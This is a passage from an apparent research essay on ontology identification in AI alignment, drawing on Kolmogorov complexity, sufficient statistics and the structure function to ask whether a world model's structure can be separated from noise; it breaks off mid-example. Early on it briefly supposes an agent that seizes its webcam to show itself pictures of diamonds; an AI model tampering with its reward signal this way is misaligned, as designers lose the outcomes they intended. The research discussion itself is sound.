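# Separating structure from noise as a basis for ontology identification

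## The problem of finding concepts inside a model of the world

An agent's ontology is the set of concepts in which its model describes the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of that model correspond to the things the agent's designers meant its values to be about. Learning makes the problem harder because it can cause an ontology shift, a change in the concepts themselves, such as from atoms to quantum fields. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, provides a way to divide any description into structure and noise. Some researchers hope this division could help find the relevant parts of the model.

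The usual illustration is a machine that makes diamonds. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify a program that would create as much diamond as possible when run on an unphysically large computer. The goal is deliberately simple, and writing it down doesn't require settling what humans value. *Diamond maximizer* equates the amount of diamond with the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, whatever its number of neutrons. A whole history of the universe is scored by the total spacetime interval that carbon atoms spend in that condition. In a simplified version, the program runs on a computer that the physical world cannot alter, and it meets no other agent of its kind, so it avoids the problems of reasoning about itself or about rivals. Yudkowsky thought the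 remaining problem was plausibly just ontology identification.

A programmer who tries to write this goal into a utility function, the rule by which an agent scores outcomes, may not know what the world ultimately consists of. A carbon nucleus has six protons and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something that physics has yet to discover. Even a programmer who knows the physics perfectly may have no idea how the agent's model represents it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, distinguishes these two gaps in knowledge.

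The problem of representation is clearest in AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses are all the Turing machines (idealised computers) that take the agent's actions as input and print a stream of predicted sensations and rewards. As evidence comes in, AIXI gives more weight to the machines that have predicted well, and the highest-weighted ones presumably contain some representation of the agent's surroundings.

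Suppose AIXI has a webcam. The programmer knows what the winning machine's output means, because it has to match the bits coming from the webcam, but knows nothing about the rest of the machine. It may contain an atomically detailed model of the room in an unknown format. It may also work in a way that nobody would guess. One example on Arbital is a machine that simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation that has evolved in it, and induces that civilisation to predict the webcam's bits. A function that counted real diamonds would then have to decode the simulated universe, decode the civilisation's thoughts, and find a concept resembling diamond among them, if there is one. There is no general rule for getting a number of diamonds from an arbitrary program.

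Agents less exotic than AIXI face a similar gap. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that learn models of the same environment. The agents may agree on the probability of everything they observe, yet their models may contain different latent variables, the unobserved quantities posited to explain observations. Agreement in prediction therefore does not by itself provide a way to translate one model's latent variables into the other's.

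One way to avoid the search is to define the goal over sensations, as AIXI does when it maximises a reward signal. However, an agent that wants pictures of diamonds can build a device that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) also finds this approach unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the environment and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. But a goal about the environment may no longer be well defined when the agent changes how it describes the environment. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that is taught classical physics and must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function refers to atoms because their movement determines temperature. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, the new model may contain no reference to atoms.

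Arbital works through such a case with a variant called AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes of classical, pre-nuclear atoms. All hypotheses now share one format, in which a carbon atom is an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function measures diamond by counting the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four others of type 6. The thought experiment assumes away two problems. First, classical physics conflicts with some surface phenomena (it predicts that a hot body radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths), so the simulation rules include whatever patches are needed to reproduce everything the programmers have seen. Second, a description of a universe of atoms does not specify where the agent is, so the agent comes with a fixed function that turns simulated photons striking the webcam into predicted webcam data. The agent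 then weighs the possible universes by the evidence and chooses the action with the greatest expected amount of diamond over some finite horizon.

Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. Common sense suggests that the agent should conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and keep making diamonds. But AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis that directly represents a universe of nuclei. The simplest explanation left to it is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe that contains this imaginary computer, and it is not obvious what it would do. Adding quantum universes to its hypotheses would not help if the utility function found no type-6 objects in them and gave them all the same score. As Arbital points out, the agent behaves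 identically whether it assigns such universes zero probability or a constant utility.

Using present-day physics instead of the physics of 1900 would avoid this particular failure, but it would mean assuming that nothing is more fundamental than quantum fields, which people have known about for less than a century. An ontology shift can also happen without a discovery in physics. An agent with limited computing power would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it found a new theory of what they are made of.

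Not everyone accepts that the diamond maximizer is a good guide to the difficulty. A commenter beneath the Arbital article objected that the toy goal is so easy to define that it tempts people to specify a model of the world by hand, which everybody agrees is a dead end for real systems. A system that had learned from its perceptions what the word "programmer" refers to could, on this view, use the same mechanism to work out the reference again under a new physics. The objection tells against hand-written goals. It has less force against the problem of representation, since a learned reference must still attach to something in the model, and the commenter granted that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem. The essay *deconfusing ontology in ai alignment* raises a more basic doubt, whether there is good reason to expect distinct ontologies to emerge in artificial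 minds at all. (Its usage is also narrower: "ontology identification" there means extracting an ontology from a neural network, and "ontology mismatch" means translating human concepts into it.)

The importance of the problem depends on how alien an advanced system's concepts would be. John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, worked through the extreme case in which no faithful translation of human concepts exists. Instructions would then fail along with values, because the system could not represent what the words mean, and a system built to keep humans around would preserve whatever fitted its own conception of a human. Wentworth gave perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI concepts will be this foreign where it matters. A reply to the essay argued that concepts used purely for prediction, such as the electron, are likely to overlap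 with human ones, while concepts that involve the agent's actions or its own internals will diverge more. The reply put human values in the second, harder group, though diamond would seem to belong in the first.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a bit string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give basic examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it and the number 10,000 takes only about 14 bits to write. A fixed program can print the first n bits of π when given n, so their complexity grows no faster than log n (logarithms here are to base 2).

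A record of n fair coin tosses almost always has complexity close to n, because there are fewer than 2^m descriptions shorter than m bits. Fewer than 1 in 2^k strings of length n can therefore be compressed by more than k bits. For k = 10, that is less than one string in a thousand. Much real data is less compressible than the digits of π but more compressible than fair coin tosses. For example, tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten compress to roughly 0.47 bits per toss, and with overwhelming probability no program does appreciably better on a long sequence.

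The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. Let x be a random string of n bits, and let y be the same string with every bit flipped. Then K(x) is about n, while K(x|y) is a small constant, the length of a program that flips every bit.

Changing the programming language changes these quantities by at most a constant. Adding a Java interpreter written in LISP to the front of any Java program for x turns it into a LISP program for x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. Since the constant does not depend on x, it hardly matters for very long strings. For a string of twenty bits it can dominate the total, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi attach little meaning to the exact complexity of one particular string.

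No program computes K. If one did, another program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with complexity at least m. That program would consist of a fixed part, say 1,000 bits, and about 2 log m bits to state m. For m = 2,000 it would be about 1,022 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than 2,000 bits can print, which is a contradiction. One can approach K(x) from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate never gets worse, but in general there is no way to tell whether it is already good. An ordinary file compressor such as gzip quickly gives a cruder upper bound.

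Most theorems about dividing information into structure and noise hold only to logarithmic precision, that is, up to an error of order log n for strings of n bits. One example is the rule that describing x and y together takes K(x) + K(y|x) bits. Grünwald and Vitányi note that in this form the rule needs unavoidable logarithmic correction terms. For a string of a million bits, log n is about 20, so the error is some multiple of 20 bits. This error is negligible compared with the whole string, but it may be large enough to hide a feature that takes only a few dozen bits to state.

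### Structure, noise and a five-premise argument

K(x) counts every bit of information in x alike. For a record of coin tosses, the shortest program is almost always as long as the record itself, and all of its bits are accidental. Observations of the planets also contain structure. Grünwald and Vitányi describe such observations with a string in two parts. The first part gives the laws of gravity, which are the structure in the data, together with the settings of the observation. The second part gives the measurement errors, which are the noise. A description of this form, which specifies a model and then the data within that model, is a two-part code.

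Describing a string x in two parts, a model and noise, need not make the description longer. A theorem of Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi states that, up to a constant, K(x) is the smallest possible sum of the complexity of a Turing machine and the length of an input on which that machine prints x. The machine serves as the model and the input as the noise. But the theorem doesn't determine how to divide the information in x between them. The simplest machine that prints x without any input puts all the information in the model. A universal machine, which can run any program, can take the shortest program for x as its input, which puts all the information in the noise. Both codes reach the minimum up to a constant, so a further rule is needed to select the model that captures only the regularities in x. The theory bases that rule on sufficient statistics, which are roughly models that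 can serve as the first part of a code without making the whole code longer than the minimum.

An agent that predicts its observations well can also compress them. If its model includes diamonds, they presumably belong with the structure, such as laws, rather than with the noise, such as measurement errors. If the observations determine what counts as structure, every good model of them should contain the same structure, whatever format the agent stores it in. A designer could look for diamond in that structure, and look again after an ontology shift. This hope rests on five premises, which the later sections test.

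1. The information in a world model divides into structure and noise.
2. The division is unique. If it were not, two agents could each divide the same observations correctly and end up with different structures.
3. The structural part is about the world. A short description of the data might owe its brevity to something else, such as facts about the behaviour of programs.
4. A real agent can find the structural part or approximate it, even though K itself is uncomputable.
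5. Designers can pick single concepts out of the structural part and attach values to them. The model of the planets contains gravity, masses and orbits all in one program, and a designer who cares about one planet has to find that planet in it. Attaching a value may also call for decisions that the data do not make, such as whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts towards diamond.

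## Sufficient statistics and the structure function

In the 1970s Kolmogorov proposed a rule for selecting the model in a two-part code. In his version, a model of a string x is any finite set S of strings that contains x. Its complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that prints a list of all the members of S and then halts. Specifying the position of x in that list takes log|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members, so the two-part code is K(S) + log|S| bits long.

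A fixed program can print x from the two parts, so the code is never shorter than K(x) by more than a constant. A set S is a sufficient statistic for x if its code comes close to this minimum:

K(S) + log|S| ≈ K(x).

Some theorems allow only a constant gap between the two sides, and others allow a gap of order log n. A minimal sufficient statistic is a sufficient statistic S with the lowest complexity K(S), which is the number of structural bits in x. The remaining log|S| bits are noise. Every string x has at least one sufficient statistic, the set {x}, which takes about K(x) bits to describe and needs no further bits to identify x. The premise that information divides into structure and noise therefore holds for every string, although nothing so far rules out a division that puts all the information on one side.

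The name comes from classical statistics, where a statistic is any function of the data, and a sufficient one keeps all the information in the data about an unknown parameter. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, give the example of a coin with unknown bias. The number of heads is sufficient because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely whatever the bias, so the order of the tosses gives no further information about it. The classical notion concerns averages over all the data that a family of models might produce, whereas Kolmogorov's algorithmic notion concerns one string and one model. Gács and colleagues proved that a function is sufficient in the classical sense exactly when, with high probability, it yields an algorithmic sufficient statistic, under a version of the definition that takes the parameter as given.

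Sufficiency is equivalent to a pair of conditions. The string must determine the model, so that K(S|x) ≈ 0, and the model must leave no regularity in x unexplained, so that K(x|S) ≈ log|S|. The proof rests on the rule that describing two objects together takes the same number of bits in either order:

K(x) + K(S|x) ≈ K(S) + K(x|S).

Solving for K(S), then adding log|S| and subtracting K(x), gives

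K(S) + log|S| − K(x) ≈ K(S|x) + (log|S| − K(x|S)).

The left side is the excess length of the two-part code over the shortest program for x. Neither term on the right can be appreciably negative, since complexity is never below zero and log|S| bits are always enough to specify x by its position in S. The excess is therefore close to zero exactly when both terms are. This all holds to logarithmic precision.

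### A million tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin with a 90% chance of heads lands heads exactly 900,000 times in a million tosses. The string x records the tosses in order, with a 1 for each head and a 0 for each tail. Unless the sequence is very unusual, K(x) is about 469,000 bits. Three models of x compare as follows.

| Model S | Bits to describe S | Bits for the position of x in S | Total |
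|---|---|---|---|
| The singleton {x} | about 469,000 | 0 | about 469,000 |
| All strings of a million bits | some tens | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| All strings of a million bits with 900,000 ones | some tens | 468,986 | about 469,000 |

The set of all strings is not sufficient. It doesn't reflect the bias of the coin, so describing x with it takes 531,000 extra bits. The singleton and the set with the right count of ones are both sufficient, but the singleton includes every accident of the tosses in the model. The set with the right count can be described by the length and the count, at most 20 bits each, plus a short program that lists the strings. No sufficient statistic can be much simpler than that. So x contains some tens of bits of structure and about 469,000 bits of noise.

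Many overfitted models lie between these two sufficient ones. One is the set of strings that have 900,000 ones and begin with the same thousand tosses as x. Describing those tosses adds about 469 bits to the model and removes about 469 bits from the position. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) explain in *Algorithmic statistics* that one can split any model into 2^s equal parts and keep the part that contains x. This moves s bits from the position to the model and leaves the total almost unchanged. There is no general way to move bits back, so the definition requires the simplest sufficient statistic.

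The position must also be counted at its full length of log|S| bits, even when x has a shorter description within S. If K(x|S) replaced log|S|, the set of all million-bit strings would tie with the right answer, because that set is simple and the shortest program for x takes about 469,000 bits with or without it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi make the same point in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* with a string of zeros. With K(x|S), a fair coin would explain the zeros as well as a coin that can only land on zero.

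A computable probability distribution P can replace the set, with −log P(x) replacing log|S|. If P describes independent tosses with a 0.9 chance of heads, −log P(x) is 468,996 bits, ten more than log|S| for the set of strings with the right number of heads. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the choice between a set and a distribution never matters to logarithmic precision, because any P can be converted into the set of all strings at least roughly as probable as x. This set is almost as simple as P, and picking out x from it takes almost the same number of bits as under P.

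### The structure function

The structure function records how well models of limited complexity can do. For each number α,

h_x(α) = the smallest value of log|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

When h_x is plotted against α, the sufficiency line is the diagonal h = K(x) − α, where the two-part code is exactly as long as the shortest program. The curve of h_x cannot pass below this line by more than a constant. Because any model can be split, the curve falls by at least one bit for each bit added to α. Once the curve reaches the line, it must therefore follow the line down. The minimal sufficient statistic is at the point where they first meet.

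A million-bit string from a fair coin has a complexity of about a million bits. The set of all million-bit strings is simple and contains it, so its curve is on the sufficiency line almost from the start and runs diagonally down to zero at α ≈ 1,000,000. A string of a million zeros has a complexity of a few tens of bits, and its curve drops to zero as soon as α is large enough to describe the singleton. The curve of the biased coin string begins at 1,000,000, where α is only large enough to describe the set of all strings. Within a few tens of bits, α is large enough to specify the number of ones too. The curve then drops sharply to about 469,000, meets the sufficiency line, and follows it down to zero at α ≈ 469,000.

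All three strings have very little structure by this measure. The biased coin string has a few tens of structural bits, which theorems that hold only to logarithmic precision cannot distinguish from zero. The effect of the bias is still detectable at that precision, because it lowers the point where the curve meets the line by more than half a million bits.

The curve also changes little under many changes of format. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that if a computable function f maps the set of all strings one-to-one onto itself, the curves of x and f(x) agree up to an error of about K(f). The result fails for one natural recoding, the replacement of x by its own shortest program. That program is incompressible, so its curve is that of a random string, however much structure x had. A designer could therefore hope to find the same structure in an agent's data after a simple, reversible change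 of format, but not in a perfectly compressed record modeled by itself.

### Typical models and sufficient models

Two quantities measure how far a model falls short. The randomness deficiency of x in S is log|S| − K(x|S), the number of bits by which x can be compressed given S. The optimality deficiency is K(S) + log|S| − K(x), the excess length of the two-part code. By the equation above, the optimality deficiency equals the randomness deficiency plus K(S|x).

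If x has a small randomness deficiency, it is a typical member of S, so it has every simple property that nearly all members of S share. At most one member in 2^c has a deficiency above c bits. The biased coin string has a deficiency of about 531,000 bits in the set of all million-bit strings, because its surplus of ones is a simple property that hardly any strings in that set have.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate typicality with a picture of rain. A sender with little bandwidth can transmit only that the picture shows rain, and the receiver can place the drops at random. If the original was a typical picture of rain, the copy serves just as well. Gács and colleagues observe that the relevant information in a painting might be the image, the brush strokes or something finer, depending on what interests the viewer. They want a mathematical condition that forces a sensible division between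 relevant information and noise, and typicality alone does not provide one.

A string can be typical of a model even when half of the model's content has nothing to do with the string. Let x and y be two independent random strings of n bits, and let S = {x, y}. Given S, one bit is enough to identify x, and log|S| is also 1, so the randomness deficiency is about zero. But describing S takes about 2n bits, so the optimality deficiency is 2n + 1 − n, or about n. Those n bits are the description of y.

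Such a model can always be improved. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that if the optimality deficiency of S exceeds its randomness deficiency by k bits, some other set is simpler by k bits and has an optimality deficiency no larger than the randomness deficiency of S. For S = {x, y}, where k is about n, the singleton {x} is such a set. The general proof is a counting argument:

- If K(S|x) is about k, then x must belong to about 2^k sets that are as simple and as small as S. With fewer, a short number would pick out S from a list that anyone could compute from x.
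- Strings that belong to so many of these sets are relatively rare, and an algorithm can list them in batches whose number is smaller by a factor of about 2^k.
- The batch that contains x is a model no larger than S, and naming it takes k fewer bits.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved the corresponding result for the whole curve. The least randomness deficiency among models of complexity at most α is, to logarithmic precision, h_x(α) + α − K(x), which is the height of the curve above the sufficiency line. So searching for the smallest set within a complexity limit also finds a model for which x is as typical as that limit allows. This matters because nobody can check typicality directly. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine several scientists competing to explain the same data. A model's inventor cannot convince the others that its randomness deficiency is negligible, but they can all compare the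 lengths of the proposed two-part codes.

A good fit does not establish where the data came from. Vereshchagin and Vitányi consider 100,000 flips of a fair coin that all happen to come up zero. A method that named the fair coin as the source would be right but would surely be a bad method. Sufficiency relates one string to one model, so any claim that the model describes the process behind the data needs a further argument.

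### Sophistication and total programs

In 1988 the computer scientist Moshe Koppel arrived at nearly the same definition by way of programs instead of sets. He wanted to measure the least amount of planning that must have gone into generating a string. A simple string needs little planning, and neither does a random one. Koppel described a string x by a program P and an input D on which P prints x, and required P to be a total program, one that halts on every input. The sophistication of x at overhead c is the length of the shortest P for which some D gives

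|P| + |D| ≤ K(x) + c,

where |P| and |D| are lengths in bits.

Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) show in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* how this definition translates into Kolmogorov's. Let S be the set of all outputs of P on inputs of the same length as D. Then log|S| is at most |D|. Since P always halts, a program that contains P and the length of D can print all of S, so K(S) is at most slightly larger than |P|. Conversely, any finite set S yields a total program that takes a number and prints the member of S at that position, wrapping around when the number is too large. The sophistication of x is therefore the complexity of its minimal sufficient statistic, to logarithmic precision.

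Totality excludes the universal machine, which runs forever on some inputs. If P could be universal, it would have constant length for every string, and no string would have any structure. Similarly, the definition of K(S) requires a program that prints all of S and halts, which signals that the list is complete. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that if a program could print the members one by one without ever indicating the end, the set of all strings of complexity at most k would be a good model for any string of complexity k. Specifying this set takes only the number k, so every string would again have almost no structure.

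Unlike Kolmogorov, Koppel required every description of a string to describe its initial segments as well, and he used the overhead c as the variable instead of α. On the graph of h_x, sophistication at overhead c is the smallest α at which the curve comes within c bits of the sufficiency line. Almost any reasonable c gives the same answer for the biased coin string, but the choice of c can matter a great deal when the curve has no sharp corner.

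### Kolmogorov's talks

Kolmogorov published very little of this himself, and historians of the subject rely on abstracts, his students and recollections. In his 1965 paper on complexity, he remarked that some objects may have very short programs that all take unrealistically long to run. He planned to study elsewhere how the length of the shortest program depends on the time allowed, but he never published that study.

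Kolmogorov presented the structure function at a symposium in Tallinn. The information theorist Thomas Cover later dated the talk to 1974, but Semenov and colleagues place it in June 1973, based on the printed abstracts. A photograph shows the definition on the blackboard behind Kolmogorov. The only account in his own words is an abstract of a few lines for a talk to the Moscow Mathematical Society on 16 April 1974. In it, he distinguishes two senses of randomness. An object without a simple description is random in a merely negative sense. It is positively, "probabilistically" random only if its structure function reaches some value at a relatively small complexity and from there falls by one bit for each additional bit of complexity. Both the fair coin string and the biased one meet this condition.

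A string is (α, β)-stochastic if it belongs to some set of complexity at most α in which its randomness deficiency is at most β. When both numbers are small, the string is a typical member of a simple set. The definition became known through a talk in 1981, where Vereshchagin and Shen learned it, but they think Kolmogorov probably formulated it in the 1970s.

The purpose of the structure function puzzled people at first. Cover recalled spending "many long hours trying to understand the motivation" for it. In a 1985 publication, he interpreted the simplest set on the sufficiency line as a sufficient statistic that captures all the structure of x. Yet when Cover, Péter Gács and Robert Gray surveyed Kolmogorov's work in 1989, they preferred to present the randomness deficiency, whose meaning was clearer. The proof that h_x determines the best possible fit came more than a decade later, and Vereshchagin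 and Vitányi regard it as vindicating the original proposal.

### One curve from three definitions

Kolmogorov's unpublished plan concerned running time, and it leads to the same curve. Write K^t(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. As t grows, this number falls until it reaches K(x). The relevant scale of time is extreme. Let B(α) be the largest number of complexity at most α. Up to a constant change in α, it is also the longest time for which any program of at most α bits runs before halting. It grows faster than any computable function, so it makes no difference to the result whether one counts time or memory, or which type of computer one chooses. To logarithmic precision, three quantities are then equal for every α up to K(x):

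- h_x(α) + α − K(x), the height of the structure function above the sufficiency line;
- the smallest β for which x is (α, β)-stochastic;
- K^t(x) − K(x) with t = B(α), the extra program length needed to print x within that time.

The first two are equal by the result about best fit. The link with time needs an argument in each direction. Suppose S contains x and has complexity α. The two-part code based on S is a program for x. It spends most of its running time printing the members of S, and any α-bit program that halts does so within about B(α) steps. Hence x has a program of length α + log|S| that finishes within about B(α) steps.

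Conversely, suppose that x has a program of α + j bits that finishes within B(α) steps. B(α) is not computable, but one can estimate it by running all programs of up to α bits and keeping the largest number printed so far. This estimate rises at most about 2^α times. After each rise, collect the new strings that programs of α + j bits can print within the new limit. This gives at most about 2^(α+j) strings in about 2^α batches. Cutting any batch larger than 2^j into pieces of at most 2^j strings still leaves only about 2^α pieces, so α bits suffice to name the piece that contains x. That piece is a model of complexity α with log|S| at most j. Vereshchagin and Shen give this second argument in detail, and they also derive the same curve from the position of x in a list of all strings of bounded complexity.

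A string with a lot of structure is therefore one whose shortest programs take extremely long to run. This agrees with the physicist Charles Bennett's measure of an object's "logical depth", which is the time needed to generate it from a nearly shortest program. Several independent definitions lead to the same curve, which is good evidence that the curve is not an artefact of choosing finite sets as models. The agreement on running time has little to do with practical computation, however, because a program of a few hundred bits can already specify a number far larger than the number of steps any physical computer could carry out.

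### Which curves occur

For a string of length n and complexity k, the curve obviously starts no higher than n, reaches zero at α = k, and falls by at least one bit for each bit added to α. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that these are the only constraints. For every curve that meets them, some string of length n and complexity about k has a structure function that follows the curve, with an error of order log n plus the complexity of the curve.

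Given the desired curve h, the proof rules out every string that belongs to a set of some complexity α with fewer than 2^h(α) members. The two-part codes for members of these sets are all shorter than n bits. There are fewer than 2^n such codes, so at least one string of length n is not ruled out. The proof takes x to be the first such string in alphabetical order, so the structure function of x never falls below h.

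It remains to show that the structure function does not stay above h. For a given α, the construction starts with the set of the first 2^h(α) strings of length n. It runs all programs, and whenever one prints a set that is too good, it crosses out that set's members. Once every string in the current set is crossed out, it replaces the set with the first 2^h(α) remaining strings. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the set is replaced at most 2^(α+1) times. A number of about α bits therefore identifies the last set, which contains x and has the required size.

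Two strings of a million bits, each with complexity 500,000, can thus have completely different curves. If the string is 500,000 fair coin tosses followed by 500,000 zeros, the curve drops at once to the sufficiency line, and nearly all the string's information is noise. At the other extreme, the curve starts at 1,000,000 and falls by only one bit for each bit of α until α reaches 500,000, where it drops from 500,000 to zero. No model much simpler than such a string does better than the set of all strings cut into pieces. The minimal sufficient statistic is the singleton, so all 500,000 bits count as structure. Vereshchagin and Shen call such strings antistochastic and report that any 500,000 of the million bits, together with a hint of order log n bits, determine all the others. Between these extremes there are strings whose curves descend gradually or in several drops.

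The theorem proves that these strings exist mathematically, but not that they occur in practice. A string sampled from a simple distribution has a randomness deficiency above c with probability at most 2^−c, so such sampling will almost never produce an antistochastic string. The computer scientist Leonid Levin had proved a less precise version of the theorem after Kolmogorov asked him how the structure function could behave. He told Vitányi in 2002 that he never published it because he did not believe that such strings, which must contain a lot of information about the halting problem, could exist in the world.

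### What an algorithm can find

An algorithm can approach h_x(α) from above, as it can K(x), by keeping the smallest set containing x that any program of at most α bits has printed so far. The final set gives nearly the best fit possible at that complexity, but there is again no way to tell when the search has found it. A search stopped early can still be useful. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that if one switches models only when the two-part code becomes shorter by a sufficiently large multiple of log n, each switch also improves the fit, provided that the program for the old model was already as short as possible.

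No algorithm can compute the curve for every x, even if it is given the exact value of K(x) and allowed an error of n/(10 log n) bits, or about 5,000 bits for a string of a million bits. Nor can any algorithm find a minimal sufficient statistic from x and K(x) to a reasonable precision. The randomness deficiency is even harder to approximate, since no algorithm can approach its least value at a given complexity steadily from above or from below, even with a large margin of error. A real agent, or its designers, trying to find the structural part of a world model would therefore have only an approximation that improves over time, and more computation might replace it with a quite different model.

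Andrei Muchnik proved that an algorithm can compute the whole curve approximately if it receives both K(x) and α₀, the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic. The algorithm enumerates all objects of complexity at most K(x) until x appears. By then nearly every set of complexity below α₀ has also appeared, so the algorithm can compute the curve to the left of α₀ from its list. To the right of α₀, the curve follows the sufficiency line.

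## Three ways in which the split fails to be unique

Classical statistics also has minimal sufficient statistics, and there they are unique. Three tosses of a coin with unknown bias have eight possible outcomes. A statistic sorts these outcomes into classes, and only the classes matter. The number of heads, the number of tails and the proportion of heads are different functions, but each gives the same four classes, of sizes one, three, three and one. Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, points out that some sufficient statistic always has the coarsest classes, meaning that the classes of every other sufficient statistic subdivide them.

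The proof starts with any set of probabilities for the bias. A statistic is sufficient if learning a record's class always changes these probabilities exactly as learning the record itself would. Two records in the same class must therefore lead to the same probabilities. If we group together all records that lead to the same probabilities, whatever the starting probabilities, this grouping is itself sufficient, and any other sufficient statistic can only subdivide it.

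Computational mechanics, a theory of pattern in random processes, applies the same idea to predicting a process that emits an endless sequence of symbols with known probabilities. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. For example, if a 1 follows every 0 and a fair coin toss decides what follows a 1, only the last symbol affects the future, so the process has two causal states. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in 2001 that causal states predict as well as the full history does, and that any other summary that predicts equally well subdivides them. The simplest such summary is therefore unique, except that the states can be renamed and histories of probability zero can be reassigned.

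In both cases somebody has supplied the probabilities. They cover the data that did not occur, so one can compare two records and check whether the difference between them matters. They also determine what the summary is for. The statistician R. A. Fisher wanted a statistic to "summarise the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample", and "relevant" has a definite meaning once there is a parameter to estimate or a future to predict. Which summary is sufficient depends on the family of distributions. If each toss may depend on the one before, the number of heads is no longer sufficient, and one needs the first toss and a count of each kind of consecutive pair.

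Kolmogorov's theory uses only the string x and, as Bédard (2020) notes in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, ignores everything else the object could have been. Every finite set that contains x is a candidate model, and we have to choose among them by code length. Vereshchagin and Shen concede that this situation is unusual, since researchers usually know something about an experiment beforehand and can often repeat it.

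Two agents that assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe would have the same causal states, however different their internal variables. But a causal state summarises everything in the history that bears on the future, so it does not single out the information about diamond.

### A curve that leaves the line gradually

A model counts as sufficient if its two-part code is within c bits of K(x), where c is a tolerance we have to choose. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow once proposed setting c to zero, with the length of x given. Vereshchagin objects that some strings might then have no sufficient statistic.

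The choice hardly matters for the biased coin string, but Vereshchagin described a string for which it matters at every point. Because almost any curve that meets the basic constraints is the structure function of some string, it was enough to specify a suitable curve. Take a large number k and a much smaller number d. The string x has length 2k and complexity about k, and once α is large enough to describe the simplest sets,

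h_x(α) = (k − α)(1 + d/k).

The two-part code is α + h_x(α) bits long. Subtracting K(x), which is about k, gives the excess:

excess = d(1 − α/k).

The excess shrinks steadily from d to zero as α grows from zero to k. Sophistication at tolerance c is the smallest α for which the excess is at most c. Solving for α gives

α = k − c(k/d).

With k = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, this is 1,000,000 − 1,000c. Each extra bit of tolerance removes about 1,000 bits from the structural part.

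| Tolerance c | Structural bits | Bits for the position of x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900,000 | 100,100 | 1,000,100 |
| 250 | 750,000 | 250,250 | 1,000,250 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 500,500 | 1,000,500 |
| 1,000 | close to 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |

All four codes are within 0.1% of the length of the shortest program, but the structural part ranges from almost none to 90% of the information in x. The formula has an error in c of some multiple of log n, which is about 21 for this string. The factor of 1,000 also magnifies that error, so the theorem cannot resolve a one-bit change in the tolerance, though it easily resolves a change of several hundred bits.

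The instability also occurs at tolerances that do not grow with n. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, proved that there is a constant e such that, for every large enough c, infinitely many strings lose structural bits amounting to at least three quarters of their length when the tolerance rises from c to c + e log c. A larger e brings the loss as close to the whole length as one likes. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the tolerance, not a single number. Bédard agrees, calls c a "resolution parameter" and works with the whole curve of sophistication against c.

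That is mathematically reasonable, since the curve is well defined to logarithmic precision. It helps a designer less, because a designer needs a particular model in which to search for diamond. The curve gives a different model at each tolerance, and the data give no reason to prefer any one tolerance.

How much this matters depends on the source of the data. For Vereshchagin's string, every model of complexity 500,000 leaves a randomness deficiency of at least about 500 bits, so a source that simple would produce such a string with probability at most about 2^−500.

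### Two minimal models of one string

A sharp corner in the curve settles the number of structural bits, but two very different models can lie at that corner. Vereshchagin's example starts from an antistochastic string y, which has a million bits and a complexity of 500,000. Specifically, y is the first million-bit string in alphabetical order that belongs to no set of complexity below 500,000 with at most 2^500,000 members. Let z be a record of 500,000 fair coin tosses, independent of y, and let x be y followed by z. The complexity of x is about 1,000,000. The half that comes from z is plainly noise, so removing the noise from x ought to leave y.

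The curve of x starts at 1,500,000 and falls by one bit for each bit of α until α reaches 500,000. There it drops from 1,000,000 to 500,000, meets the sufficiency line and follows it down to zero. Any tolerance well above the logarithmic error and below 500,000 bits gives the same sophistication, about 500,000. But these two sets both reach the corner:

- A contains every string that consists of y followed by any 500,000 bits.
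- B contains all the members of A, together with every string of 1,500,000 bits whose complexity is below 500,000.

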